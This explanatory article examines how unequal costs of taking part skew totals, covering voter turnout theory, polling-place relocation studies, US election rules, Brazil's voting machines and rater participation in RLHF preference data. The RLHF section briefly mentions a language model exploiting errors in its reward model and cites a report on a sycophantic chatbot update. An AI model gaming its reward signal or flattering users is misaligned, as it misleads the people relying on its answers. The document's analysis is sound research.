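# Uneven participation costs in human feedback on AI and in elections

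## When the cost of taking part changes a total

An election result, a survey estimate and the ratings used to develop an AI model are all totals of individual people's answers. Each total should reflect a target population, such as all eligible voters or all users of a chatbot, but usually only part of that population answers. The participation cost, which may be time, effort, travel or lost earnings, is higher for some people than for others. A voter with a car can reach a polling place more easily than a shift worker who depends on buses, and a chatbot user with a free evening has more time to rate answers than one working to a deadline.

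If the people who can take part easily also hold different views from everyone else, the total moves towards their views. The skew is the difference between the collected total and the total the whole target population would have given. Political scientists and survey statisticians have worked on this problem for decades. AI developers face a version of it because they train and test models on people's judgements.

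### The decision to vote

The standard account of why people vote begins with Anthony Downs, who in 1957 treated voting as a choice with costs and benefits. *Asymmetric Partisan Voter Turnout Games* (Guage and Fu, 2021) presents the argument as a rule that a person votes only if pB − C is positive, where p is the probability that this one vote decides the election, B is how much the person expects to gain if the preferred candidate wins, and C is the participation cost, including the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time.

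The difficulty is that p, the chance that one vote decides the election, is usually very small. Guage and Fu put it below one in ten million for a US presidential election. Someone who valued the right winner at $10,000 would then gain, on average, less than a tenth of a cent by voting, which is not worth the effort of even a short walk to the polling place. The chance is still small in smaller contests. In US congressional and state elections, about one vote in 100,000 went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. By this calculation, almost nobody should vote. Yet if nobody else voted, a single vote would decide the election and p would be close to one, so staying at home cannot be the right choice for everybody either. In practice, people vote in large numbers.

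William Riker and Peter Ordeshook proposed a repair in 1968. They added a term D for the benefit that a person gets from the act of voting itself, whoever wins, such as the satisfaction of having done a civic duty. A person then votes if

pB − C + D > 0.

Critics objected that the duty term, D, makes the theory empty because it can explain any level of turnout if one assumes enough duty. Ordeshook (2006) replied in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, a later commentary on the original paper, that hunger is just as private a motive, yet nobody calls it a tautology to explain a visit to a restaurant by hunger. This reply answers the logical objection better than the empirical ones. Guage and Fu point out that a sense of duty does not explain why turnout in the same region changes with the type of election, and that the model fits data from a single year better than data from several. Many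 studies also find higher turnout in close contests and small electorates, which suggests that p, the chance of casting the deciding vote, does affect turnout.

Much of this dispute doesn't need to be settled to study unequal costs. In a large electorate pB is close to zero, so the decision to vote depends mostly on whether D exceeds C. People with a strong sense of duty will put up with a long queue. A small extra cost stops only those whose D was barely above C. The number of such people has to be measured, and a 2003 election in Los Angeles County, which had fewer polling places than usual, provides one measurement. The same extra cost can affect groups unequally if one has more people near that margin than another.

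### From preference labels to a trained model

Human judgements enter AI training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer starts with a language model that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and trains it further on good example answers. Raters then choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and each recorded choice is called a preference label. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

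To turn the choices into scores, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, called its reward and written r, and assumes that

probability that a rater prefers X to Y = e^r(X) / (e^r(X) + e^r(Y)).

Only the difference between the two rewards affects this probability. Raters choose X half the time when the rewards are equal, 73% of the time when X's reward is higher by 1, and 88% of the time when it is higher by 2. Adding ten points to every reward would not change these probabilities, so the labels show only how answers compare, not how good they are in absolute terms. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The reward model can then score answers that no rater has seen.

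In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is imperfect, and the language model could learn to exploit its mistakes, so a penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier version. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the labels without a separate reward model, but its standard form keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. Developers now also train on feedback from other AI models and on tasks with checkable answers, so human labels are one influence among several.

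The basic Bradley-Terry formula treats all raters as sharing one set of rewards. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between raters can bias the reward model and produce a language model poorly suited to the intended population. When groups disagree, the fitted reward reflects the mix of their labels, so it depends on how many labels each group supplied.

Those labels come from hired raters, volunteers and users. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), raters are usually paid annotators working through crowdwork or contractor arrangements. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, engages such workers through data work platforms, according to its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 course lecture, Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown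 away. Volunteers rate without pay for a project they want to support, such as the open-source assistant OpenAssistant. Users rate in passing, by choosing between two answers or by giving thumbs feedback, the optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down beneath a chatbot's reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that used thumbs feedback as an additional reward signal. Anthropic (2026) lists users' feedback among the material that may have gone into Claude Sonnet 5.5.

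The voting inequality also applies fairly well to an unpaid rater. One click has a negligible chance of changing a future model, so pB is tiny, and the person clicks if private satisfaction, or irritation at a bad answer, outweighs the few seconds of effort. For a hired rater, the wage is also part of the sum and may be the largest term. Lambert lists as an open question in the field whether labels from paid raters and volunteers differ.

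### How participation and opinion combine

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people prefer answer X or answer Y. The target population is 10,000 people in two groups, A and B, and members of group B find it easier to take part.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Prefer X | 4,200 (70%) | 1,000 (25%) | 5,200 (52%) |
| Take part | 300 (5%) | 400 (10%) | 700 (7%) |
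| Take part and prefer X | 210 | 100 | 310 |

Of the 700 people who take part, 310 prefer X, which is 44.3%. The true share is 52%. The skew is therefore −7.7 percentage points, enough to turn a narrow majority for X into a clear majority for Y. A reward model fitted to a full count of this population would put X ahead of Y by 0.08. Fitted to the 700 labels, it would put X behind by 0.23. (What happens to such an error further along in training depends on more than the labels.)

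A general formula, which survey statisticians usually credit to a 1988 paper by Bethlehem, gives the same answer:

skew = covariance of participation rate and opinion ÷ mean participation rate.

The covariance measures whether people with an above-average participation rate also have above-average support for X. It is calculated here by multiplying each group's distance from the mean participation rate by its distance from the mean support, then averaging the results by group size. Group A is 2 points below the mean participation rate of 7% and 18 points above the mean support of 52%, which gives −0.02 × 0.18 = −0.0036. Group B is 3 points above the mean participation rate and 27 points below the mean support, which gives 0.03 × −0.27 = −0.0081. With the groups weighted at 60% and 40%, the average is −0.0054. Dividing by the mean participation rate, 0.07, gives −0.077, which matches the 7.7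 points found by counting.

Unequal costs skew a total only if they change who takes part and participation is correlated with opinion. If either condition fails, the covariance is zero. Suppose 52% of each group preferred X. Group B would still take part at twice the rate of group A, but 364 of the 700 answers, still 52%, would favor X.

Low participation alone does not cause a skew or make one worse. If some new burden halved both rates, 150 people from group A and 200 from group B would take part, and 155 of the 350 would prefer X. The share would still be 44.3%, because the covariance and the mean participation rate would both halve. More participation can even increase the skew. If the developer made rating easier only for group B, and its rate rose from 10% to 20%, the number of answers would grow from 700 to 1,100 and the share for X would fall to 37.3%. Tourangeau (2021), in *Science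 and survey management*, similarly warns that fieldwork that concentrates on the people who are easiest to get may simply bring in more respondents like those who have already answered. Raising the lower rate, or raising both by the same number of points, does reduce the skew. At rates of 45% and 50%, the skew in the example shrinks to 1.1 points.

The skew also equals the opinion gap, the difference in views between people who take part and people who do not, multiplied by the share of people who stay out. In the example, 52.6% of the 9,300 people who stay out prefer X, so the gap is 8.3 points. Multiplying that by 93% gives the skew of 7.7 points. In an election with high turnout, voters make up most of the population, which limits how far their total can differ from the population's. When only a few people in a hundred give ratings, the skew is almost as large as the opinion gap.

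Ratings also differ from votes in that one person can supply many labels. The formula still works if the number of labels per person replaces the participation rate. Suppose both groups took part at 5%, but each participant from group B gave two labels and each participant from group A gave one. The developer would have 300 labels from group A and 400 from group B, and the share for X would again be 44.3%. Counting the people who took part from each group would not reveal this imbalance, because both groups took part at the same rate.

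### Why a large number of answers does not help

The size of the population and the number of answers enter the formula only through the participation rate. With the proportions in the example, seven million answers from a hundred million people would have the same skew as 700 answers from 10,000. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), Meng rewrote the formula to make this clear, expressing the error as the product of the correlation between taking part and opinion, the spread of opinion in the population, and the square root of (1 − f)/f, where f is the share of the population that takes part.

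When few people take part, the square root is large, so even a weak correlation can cause a large error. In the two-group example, the correlation is only about −0.04, but the 700 answers are no more accurate than a typical random sample of 42 people. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large US survey and reporting a vote for Donald Trump in 2016. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would be as accurate as a random sample of roughly 400. Conventional margins of error don't account for the skew and shrink as answers accumulate, so Meng warns that more data makes people more confident in a wrong result.

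Research on surveys confirms that the participation rate alone is a poor guide to the error. Brick and Tourangeau reanalysed 955 estimates of bias from 59 earlier studies and found a correlation of only −0.19 between a study's response rate and the relative size of the bias in an individual estimate. The correlation was stronger, between 0.40 and 0.55 in size, when they averaged the estimates within each study and gave more weight to studies with more estimates. Differences between studies accounted for 21 to 40% of the variation in bias. The overall participation rate therefore matters somewhat, but most of the variation was between questions in the same survey. The same is probably true of raters. A pool that judges the clarity of an explanation much as the public would may still differ greatly from the public on a political or religious question.

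All of this assumes that the recorded answers are sound. Meng's equation is exact only if they are, and preference labels may not be. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often respond without holding any settled opinion. Removing the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data flipped the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Errors of that size could easily hide a skew of 7.7 points, or be mistaken for one.

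Flygare and Hedlin note in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias* that the covariance is hard to estimate because it depends on the opinions of everyone in the target population, including the people who did not take part. Researchers can partly get around this problem in elections. When officials move a polling place, voting becomes harder for some residents but not for their neighbours, and researchers can compare the two groups using the public record of who voted.

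## Los Angeles County, 2003: fewer polling places

On July 24, 2003, California called a special recall election for October 7 to decide whether to remove Governor Gray Davis from office before his term ended. Los Angeles County usually spent six months preparing for a statewide election but had two and a half for this one. It had only three weeks to secure polling places, because the booklets that told four million voters where to go had to go to press. In *Review of October 7 (and November 4) Elections*, McCormack (2003), the county's registrar, gave the lack of time as the reason for merging precincts, the small areas whose residents share a polling place.

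Alvarez, Goodrich and colleagues (2003), in *The Complexity of the California Recall Election*, add that election offices were short of money. They report 4,922 precincts in the 2002 general election and 1,786 in the recall, a cut of almost two-thirds. The recall had no local contests, so everyone in the county had the same ballot, which made merging precincts much easier. The county saved about $10 million, according to *Ballots in the balance* (2008), an article about the political scientist John McNulty in the university magazine Binghamton Research.

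To ease the change, the county mailed every voter the address of the new polling place and put up signs with maps at the old ones. People who went to the wrong place could still cast a provisional ballot, which officials count after checking that the voter is eligible. Voters cast over 100,000 of these, a county record. Turnout was 55%, the highest in an election for governor since 1994.

The merger could have reduced turnout despite that figure, because the recall was an unusually prominent election and might have drawn even more voters with the usual polling places. Brady and McNulty (2011), in *Turning Out to Vote*, therefore compared voters within the same election. They matched voters who had a new polling place with similar voters who kept their old one, and compared how often each group voted. Such matching is possible because voter rolls list people's addresses, birth dates, party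 registration and past voting. The method assumes that the matched voters would have voted at the same rate if no polling place had moved.

Among registered voters with a new polling place, voting at the polls fell by 3.03 percentage points. Absentee voting, mostly by mail, rose by 1.18 points, so turnout fell by 1.85 points. This switch to another way of taking part, called substitution, made up for about 40% of the loss at the polls. Counting only votes at polling places would have overstated the fall in turnout by more than half.

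### Finding the place and getting there

A voter with a new polling place has to find out where it is and may also have to travel farther. Brady and McNulty concluded that both the search and the extra travel reduced voting. The effect of the search can be seen separately in people whose new polling place was no farther from home than the old one. They were still about 2 points less likely to vote in person on Election Day, according to the review of this work in *Blocks as Geographic Discontinuities* (Tomkins, Yao and colleagues, 2022). If the search had a similar effect on everyone else who had to find a new polling place, it accounts for roughly two-thirds of the 3.03-point fall.

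The effect of distance in Los Angeles is less clear, because later authors report it differently. Cantoni (2020), in *A Precinct Too Far*, reports that each extra mile reduced in-person voting by up to 4 percentage points. Bagwe, Margitic and Stashko (2026), in *Polling Place Location and the Costs of Voting*, interpret the same results as a 4% fall in the likelihood of voting when a polling place moves a mile, with 1.8% due to searching for the new location and 2.2% due to distance. At a turnout of 55%, the part due to distance is only 1.2 percentage points.

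People have to find a new polling place only once, but they have to make the longer trip at every election. A study of voters whose polling place has just moved measures the combined effect of both, so it will tend to overstate the lasting effect of a longer trip.

### Equal treatment and unequal effects

Brady and McNulty found no evidence that the registrar had moved polling places more often for one party's voters than for the other's. The merger had a small partisan effect all the same, because registered Democrats responded more strongly to a change in cost than registered Republicans did. (They estimated that an effect of this size might decide about one in 200 contested House elections.)

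The voting inequality has two possible explanations. More Democrats may have been nearly indifferent between voting and staying home. Or the same change in polling place may have been a bigger burden for Democrats, for example if fewer of them had cars. The difference in turnout alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Officials can therefore produce a partisan effect without intending one. *The Politics of Locating Polling Places* (Shepherd, Fresh and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence that officials in North Carolina had placed polling places for partisan gain, but the two parties' voters may still have responded unequally.

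The merger raised a similar concern about race in 2003. The Statewide Database, a California archive of election data, forecast that it would reduce turnout in Los Angeles County by about 10,000 more minority voters than white voters. The forecast used registered voters' likely ethnicity and the distance from their homes to their polling places. The figure was a projection, not a count of what happened, and people who live far from a polling place may differ in many other ways from people who live close to one.

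### Comparing neighbours across a boundary

Two matched voters in Los Angeles could have the same age, party and voting record but live in very different neighbourhoods. Cantoni reduced this problem by comparing homes on opposite sides of a precinct boundary, often only a street apart. The sample covered four elections from 2012 to 2016 in Minneapolis and eight cities and towns in Massachusetts. Lot sizes, building values and other characteristics were similar on both sides. Cantoni counted the ballots cast from each piece of land instead of measuring turnout among registered voters, because officials remove inactive voters from the rolls and a distant polling place may discourage others from registering at all.

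Tomkins and colleagues studied blocks where neighbours vote at different polling places. They identified about 250,000 registered voters on such blocks in ten states and compared those with the longer trip to those on the same block with the shorter one in the 2016 presidential election. Clinton, Eubank and colleagues (2021), in *Polling place changes and political participation*, followed more than two million North Carolina voters through three presidential elections and compared each person's behaviour before and after a polling place moved.

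The largest study is by Bagwe and colleagues, who assembled records on over 15 million registered voters in Pennsylvania and Georgia for the 2018 midterm election. They divided the drop in voting across precinct boundaries by the increase in distance to the polling place. On the farther side of a boundary in Pennsylvania, the trip was 0.38 miles longer on average and in-person voting was about 1.1 percentage points lower, or 2.8 points per mile.

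| Study | Place and years | What differs | In-person voting on Election Day | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady and McNulty | Los Angeles County, 2003 | New polling place | −3.03 points | −1.85 points |
| Cantoni | Nine cities and towns, 2012–2016 | 0.245 miles farther | Not separated | −1 to −3 points |
| Tomkins and colleagues | Ten states, 2016 | Farther side of the block | −1.5 points | Almost no change |
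| Clinton and colleagues | North Carolina, 2008–2016 | New polling place | Lower | Almost no change |
| Bagwe and colleagues | Pennsylvania, 2018 | One mile farther | −2.8 points | −2.6 points |
| Bagwe and colleagues | Georgia, 2018 | One mile farther | −1.4 points | −0.3 points, not clearly different from zero |

The rows use different measures. Cantoni's figure is for a quarter of a mile, so it implies a far larger effect per mile than the others. The figure from Tomkins and colleagues is not per mile, and most people on the farther side of a block had less than half a mile extra to travel. Bagwe and colleagues cite it as a fall in turnout of 1.55 points per mile, but Tomkins and colleagues report a fall only in Election Day voting, which early and mail ballots offset.

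### Why the estimates differ

One reason is that some voters had an easier alternative than others. In 2018 Pennsylvania had no early voting and required an excuse for an absentee ballot. Georgia opened early voting three weeks before Election Day and let anyone vote by mail. A longer trip reduced voting at the polls in both states, but in Georgia absentee voting rose by 1.1 points per mile and offset most of the loss. Bagwe and colleagues describe this as a switch to mail, but absentee ballots made up more than half of all votes in their Georgia sample, so the category probably includes early in-person votes.

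Tomkins and colleagues likewise found the least substitution in states where few people had voted early or by mail in 2012. In North Carolina, early voting almost completely offset the drop in Election Day voting, however far the polling place moved and whatever the voter's race. Clinton and colleagues suggest that the notices mailed to affected voters helped by telling them where to go and reminding them of the election. Los Angeles County also mailed voters their polling place addresses in 2003, and turnout still fell. But the county had only 12 early voting sites, which took 42,000 of the 2.2 million votes, so a reminder could do less to offset the drop.

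Letting people vote absentee without an excuse may not help immediately. Minnesota stopped requiring an excuse in 2014, and Cantoni found no immediate drop in the effect of distance there. Georgia dropped its requirement in 2005, so its voters had 13 years to get used to absentee voting.

How people travel also matters. In Pennsylvania, Bagwe and colleagues found the largest effect among the quarter of voters who lived nearest their polling place, about 0.4 miles away on average. An extra mile to the polls made them 7.7 percentage points less likely to vote in person. For the farthest quarter, about 1.7 miles away on average, the effect was 0.9 points and not clearly different from zero. The pattern in Georgia was similar but weaker, at 2.8 points for the nearest quarter and 1.2 for the farthest.

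The people with the longest trips were the least sensitive to added distance, probably because people who live close by often walk, and a mile takes about 20 minutes on foot but only two or three by car. When Bagwe and colleagues measured the trip in minutes, assuming that everyone within a mile walked and everyone else drove, most of the pattern disappeared. In parts of Pennsylvania where many people walk to work, an extra mile reduced in-person voting by 4.2 points, compared with 1.9 points elsewhere.

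They conclude that transport probably explains the differences between voters better than demographic characteristics do. In Georgia, the effect of distance on turnout did not clearly differ between Black, Hispanic and white voters. In Pennsylvania, an extra mile reduced in-person voting by 3.9 points among Democrats and 1.0 among Republicans, but Democrats tend to live closer to their polling places, where everyone is more sensitive to distance. The same may have been true in Los Angeles. The evidence is only suggestive, because nobody recorded how individual voters travelled.

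Transport would also explain much of Cantoni's large estimate, which comes from dense cities. Bagwe and colleagues found effects of similar size in parts of Pennsylvania and Georgia that resembled Boston and Minneapolis. Cantoni's own results offer some support for this explanation. In the 2013 municipal elections, an extra mile would have cut the number of ballots by about 28% in areas with many minority residents and by 10% in areas with few. The split between areas with few cars and areas with many was almost the same, but the two characteristics overlap so much that Cantoni could not tell which was responsible. In the 2012 presidential election, the cut was about 15% in both kinds of area. People who vote only when an election seems important may be the ones whom a longer trip deters in a quieter year.

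The effect of a move also depends on the reason for it. Los Angeles closed polling places, which can lengthen queues as well as trips. In the data of Tomkins and colleagues, people with a new polling place more often lived in counties that were adding them, which the researchers suggest is one reason they found little effect on turnout. Mergers seem to affect even highly motivated voters. *Driving Saints to Sin*, a 2009 study by McNulty, Dowling and Ariotti, examined a school budget vote in New York State. In-person voting fell by more than 2 points, even though they considered the electorate highly motivated.

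The estimate can also depend heavily on the statistical method. When Bagwe and colleagues reanalysed their own Pennsylvania data with a method close to Cantoni's, they found that turnout fell by only 0.6 points per mile instead of 2.6. They think the older method gives too much weight to boundaries where the two trips differ greatly in length, since people there respond less to each extra mile, but they could not rule out other sources of bias. Because the two estimates differ fourfold for the same voters in the same election, any single figure for the effect of a mile deserves caution.

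### A precinct's share and its weight

Turnout studies show how many people stopped voting, but the effect on a county's result also depends on who they were and where they lived. Suppose a county has two precincts, East and West, with 1,000 eligible voters each, and half of those in each precinct vote on a Yes-or-No question. East votes 60% Yes, and West votes 60% No. Then the polling place in East moves, and 100 of East's 500 voters stay home.

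| | Votes in East | Yes votes in East | Yes share in East | Yes votes in the county | Yes share in the county |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 500 | 300 | 60% | 500 of 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Both sides lose a fifth of their voters | 400 | 240 | 60% | 440 of 900 | 48.9% |
| Yes loses 80 voters and No loses 20 | 400 | 220 | 55% | 420 of 900 | 46.7% |

In the second row, voting becomes equally harder for everyone in East. Its vote share stays at 60%, but it now supplies 44% of the county's votes instead of 50%. The county result moves towards West's, although nobody has changed their mind. If West had also lost a fifth of its voters, the county result would have stayed at 50%.

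In the last row, the cost falls more heavily on Yes voters, perhaps because fewer of them have cars. East loses the same weight as before, and its Yes share also drops to 55%. The county result falls by 3.3 points, 1.1 from East's smaller weight and 2.2 from the change within East. This second effect would remain even if West lost just as many voters, with equal proportions of its Yes and No voters dropping out. In the covariance formula, participation can be related to opinion between precincts, within them, or both.

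"Equally" here means in the same proportion. If Yes and No had each lost 50 voters, Yes would have lost a sixth of its support and No a quarter, and the Yes share in East would have risen to 62.5%. A move that lowers turnout in two groups by the same number of percentage points can therefore change the vote share if one group started with higher turnout.

The losses in this example are much larger than those in Los Angeles. If East's turnout fell by 1.85 points, with the loss spread evenly over both sides, the county's Yes share would drop only from 50% to 49.8%.

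The same arithmetic applies to preference labels, with groups of raters in place of precincts. Labels that match opinion within every country can still give a skewed total if raters in one country supplied too few of them.

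## From turnout to results: US election laws, Brazil and Australia

Besides moving polling places, US states make voting easier or harder by deciding how people register, who must show identification, who may vote by mail and which ballots count. Politicians fight over these rules because they expect the rules to help one party. In *How Election Rules Affect Who Wins*, Grimmer and Hersh (2024) argue that most of the rules now in dispute could change only the very closest results, and use simple arithmetic to explain why.

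### The arithmetic of a small effect

The effect of a rule depends on how many people it affects, how much it changes their turnout, and how differently they vote from everyone else. The steps that Grimmer and Hersh follow can be condensed into one formula:

change in a party's vote share = g × Δ × (q − s) ÷ T.

Here g is the affected group's share of all eligible voters, and Δ is the change in that group's turnout. q is the party's share of the votes gained or lost, and s is its share of all votes before the change. T is overall turnout after the change. The formula assumes that nobody outside the group starts or stops voting and that nobody changes which party they vote for.

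In their hypothetical case, a Democrat has just won a state by 51% to 49%, and a Republican legislature adds a new requirement for voting. It affects 4% of the electorate and lowers that group's turnout by 3 percentage points. The group votes 60% Democratic. In a state with a million eligible voters, 40,000 people are in the group and 1,200 of them stay home. Of these, 720 would have voted Democratic and 480 Republican, so the Republicans make a net gain of 240 votes. If half of the million usually vote, the Democrat's lead shrinks from 10,000 votes to 9,760, and the Democratic share falls by about 0.02 points. (Grimmer and Hersh give 0.011 points, which is the answer if nearly all of the million vote.)

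The rule also deters Republicans, which offsets two-thirds of the Democratic loss. Better targeting would help the legislature only a little. Even if all 1,200 people who stayed home were Democrats, the lead would still be 8,800 votes.

Grimmer and Hersh then apply the method to two real policies. In Orange County, California, officials automatically update the registration of people who move within the county, but only if they moved more than 90 days before an election. Comparing people who moved just before and just after that cutoff, the political scientist Seo-young Silvia Kim estimated that the policy raised movers' turnout by about 6 points, from 58% to 64%. That is a large effect, and movers made up about 100,000 of the county's 1.5 million registered voters. But their political views differed little from those of other voters. About 52% of the movers who belonged to one of the two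 main parties were Republicans, compared with 51% of all voters who belonged to one. The policy therefore added about 3,120 Republican votes and 2,880 Democratic ones, which raised the Republican share by 0.006 points.

Los Angeles County let voters who went to the wrong polling place cast provisional ballots in 2003, but Arizona rejected such voters' whole ballots, including their votes for president. In 2016 Arizona officials rejected 3,800 ballots for this reason, or 0.6% of the 618,077 cast in person on Election Day. Grimmer and Hersh used the voters' likely race to estimate that 1,988 of the rejected votes were Democratic and 1,812 were Republican, a net Republican gain of about 177. The presidential margin in the state was over 90,000. The effect was small because few votes were lost. It is also uncertain which party gained, since the sampling error allows for a small benefit to either.

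The table also includes three hypothetical cases from the same paper. In the first, turnout doubles in a small, heavily Democratic group. In the other two, a reform raises turnout by 2 points, only among renters in one case and only among Black Americans in the other.

| Case | Affected group | Change in its turnout | How the group votes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New requirement | 4% of the electorate | −3 points | 60% Democratic, against 51% overall | Republicans gain 240 votes net per million eligible |
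| Orange County | 7% of registered voters | +6 points | 52% Republican, against 51% overall | Republican share +0.006 points |
| Arizona | In-person voters on Election Day | −0.6 points | 52% Democratic among rejected ballots | Republicans gain about 177 votes net |
| Doubled turnout | 5% of the electorate | +25 points | 80% Democratic, against 20% of the rest | Republican share −1.46 points |
| Renters | 39% of the electorate | +2 points | 67% Democratic, against 46% of the rest | Democratic share +0.19 points |
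| Black Americans | 13% of the electorate | +2 points | 89% Democratic, against 48% of the rest | Democratic share +0.16 points |

A rule can also change the make-up of the electorate in one way and the result in another. Grimmer and Hersh imagine a policy that cuts turnout by 10 points among Americans with lower incomes and no college degree. Black voters' share of the electorate would fall from 10.9% to 10.3%, which one might expect to hurt Democrats. But this low-income group as a whole leaned Republican in 2020, so the Republican share would drop from 46.8% to 46.5%. Knowing that a group has lost weight is therefore not enough to predict which way a total will move. (Nor does a small partisan effect make a rule fair to the people it stops from voting, a matter that Grimmer and Hersh leave aside.)

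Combining many reforms does not necessarily produce a large partisan effect either. Grimmer and Hersh estimated what would happen if Mississippi adopted six at once, including Election Day registration, mail voting without an excuse and voting rights for people with felony convictions. Turnout would rise by about 4 percentage points, but the net effect could range from 26,000 extra votes for Democrats to 27,000 for Republicans. Most of the uncertainty comes from mail voting, because its estimated partisan effect depends on which states' data are used.

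Some critics reply that restrictive laws look harmless only because campaigns work harder to bring out voters the laws would otherwise deter. One survey analysis found that strict identification laws made non-white respondents 4.1 percentage points more likely, relative to white respondents, to report contact from a campaign. Grimmer and Hersh calculated the effect of this extra contact among Hispanic voters in Arizona in 2020. If every extra contact was a personal visit, and 4% of the people visited voted as a result, Democrats would gain 958 votes and Republicans 337, in an electorate of 3.3 million. These gains are much too small to hide a large effect of the laws.

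### A model of House elections

By contrast, *Selective Turnout, Voting Policy, and Partisan Bias* (Berry, Cox and Haile, 2026; first issued in 2025) estimates that differences in state voting rules are large enough to decide which party holds the majority in the US House of Representatives in some years.

The study used records on about 170 million registered voters in each of the 2016, 2018 and 2020 elections. These records show who voted but not for whom, so the study combined them with precinct vote totals. Comparing results across precincts with different mixes of residents helped show which kinds of people preferred which party. Some of the personal data are estimates. For example, only 31 states register voters by party, and a commercial firm estimated party affiliation in the rest.

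Their model is a version of the voting inequality. Each person has a preference B, which is positive if they want the Republican to win and negative if they want the Democrat to win. They also have a perceived cost C, which accounts for any sense of duty and for how much they think one vote matters. A person votes if the absolute value of B is greater than C, so someone with a negative C always votes.

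Berry and colleagues estimate that people with high voting costs tend to prefer Democrats. Age, income and other recorded characteristics explain part of this pattern, but much of it remains among people who share those characteristics. They then simulated a small change in voting costs in every district, enough to move turnout from 2.5% below its actual level to 2.5% above. The Republican won a majority of the people who switched between voting and staying home in only 7 of 435 districts, and less than 35% of them in 72% of districts.

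The votes of these people on the margin determine q in the formula. Grimmer and Hersh usually assume that people who respond to a rule vote like the rest of their group. If Berry and colleagues are right, those who respond are often more Democratic than the rest.

To estimate the effect of policy, Berry and colleagues scored each state on its identification rules and on the inconvenience of voting, including waiting times and the number of polling places. In their simulations, turnout among registered voters fell from 70% to 65% when every state was at least as strict as the 90th percentile on both scores, and rose to 72% when every state was at least as permissive as the 10th percentile.

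| Election | Republican seats won | With strict rules everywhere | With permissive rules everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 241 | 251 | 240 |
| 2018 | 200 | 224 | 193 |
| 2020 | 213 | 231 | 206 |

A majority takes 218 seats, so strict rules would have given Republicans the House in 2018 and 2020. The 2018 estimate is less certain, with a 95% range of 211 to 234 seats. Permissive rules would have helped Democrats much less. Berry and colleagues explain that the states whose seats depend most on voting rules tend to have permissive rules already.

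These estimates are consistent with Grimmer and Hersh's arithmetic but involve much larger numbers. Suppose an evenly divided electorate loses 5 of every 70 voters, and 65% of those lost are Democrats. The Democratic share then falls from 50% to 48.8%. A national shift of about a point would rarely change any one election, but it can tip the closest of the 435 House contests.

Grimmer and Hersh disagree with Berry and colleagues mainly about how much the rules change turnout. Grimmer and Hersh rely mostly on studies that follow states before and after a new law. One of these, by Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons, covered 2008 to 2018 and found that strict identification laws had almost no effect on turnout. Berry and colleagues had data from only three elections and relied heavily on comparisons between states. They acknowledge that strict states may differ from permissive ones in ways their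 data don't capture. They estimated that identification rules clearly raised the perceived cost of voting, but their evidence for the other inconveniences was weaker.

Berry and colleagues suggest that before-and-after studies find little effect because states adopted strict laws mostly where they matter least. This explains small effects on seats better than it explains the lack of an effect on turnout. Grimmer and Hersh, however, point to the states that gained more freedom to change their voting rules after the Supreme Court's 2013 decision in *Shelby County v. Holder*. Many of them tightened their rules, and the estimated effect on overall turnout was a rise of 0.6 points. The margin of error runs from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 3.9, so a meaningful loss is still possible. The before-and-after studies are probably the better guide to the effect of a single law, but they are much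 less informative about what would happen if every state became strict at once.

### Brazil: votes that did not count

In Brazil, a change in voting equipment had a far larger effect than these US laws. Until the mid-1990s, Brazilians voted for state legislators by writing a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot that had only written instructions. In the 1991 census, 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note. Voters also had many candidates to choose from, with 1,265 running for the state legislature in São Paulo in 1998. Many people handed in ballots that were blank or that officials could not assign to anyone.

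The electronic machine that replaced paper ballots had a keypad like a telephone's. Voters typed a candidate's number, saw the candidate's name, party and photograph, then confirmed the choice or started again. The machine displayed a warning if the number matched no candidate. The authorities mainly wanted faster and cheaper counting, and the machine's chief designer later called the drop in uncounted votes a surprise.

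Brazil did not have enough voting machines for the whole country in 1998, so with a few exceptions, only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters received them. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, compared municipalities just above and just below that cutoff. These municipalities should be alike in everything except the machines, and Fujiwara found no clear differences in their income, education or population. Officials announced the cutoff in 1998 but based it on 1996 registration figures, so towns could not adjust their numbers to get the machines.

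Just below the line, about 78% of the people who voted cast a vote that counted in the state legislative election, compared with about 90% just above it. Turnout and the share of the population registered to vote were the same on both sides. There was no jump at the line in 1994, when everyone used paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines.

Turnout figures would not have shown this change, because voting is compulsory for most Brazilian adults and people with little schooling were already going to the polls. The machines made the ballot easier to fill in. The gain was 15 to 18 points in municipalities with above-median illiteracy and 9 to 11 points in the others.

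The effect on the parties was more modest. Fujiwara placed them on a scale from 0 on the left to 10 on the right, and the average vote moved 0.22 points to the left. If the votes that already counted stayed the same, the new ones, which made up 13% of the total, must have been about 1.7 points further left than those on average. The estimated shift is fragile, because it was half as large and not clearly different from zero in the narrowest comparison, which used only places within 5,000 voters of the line.

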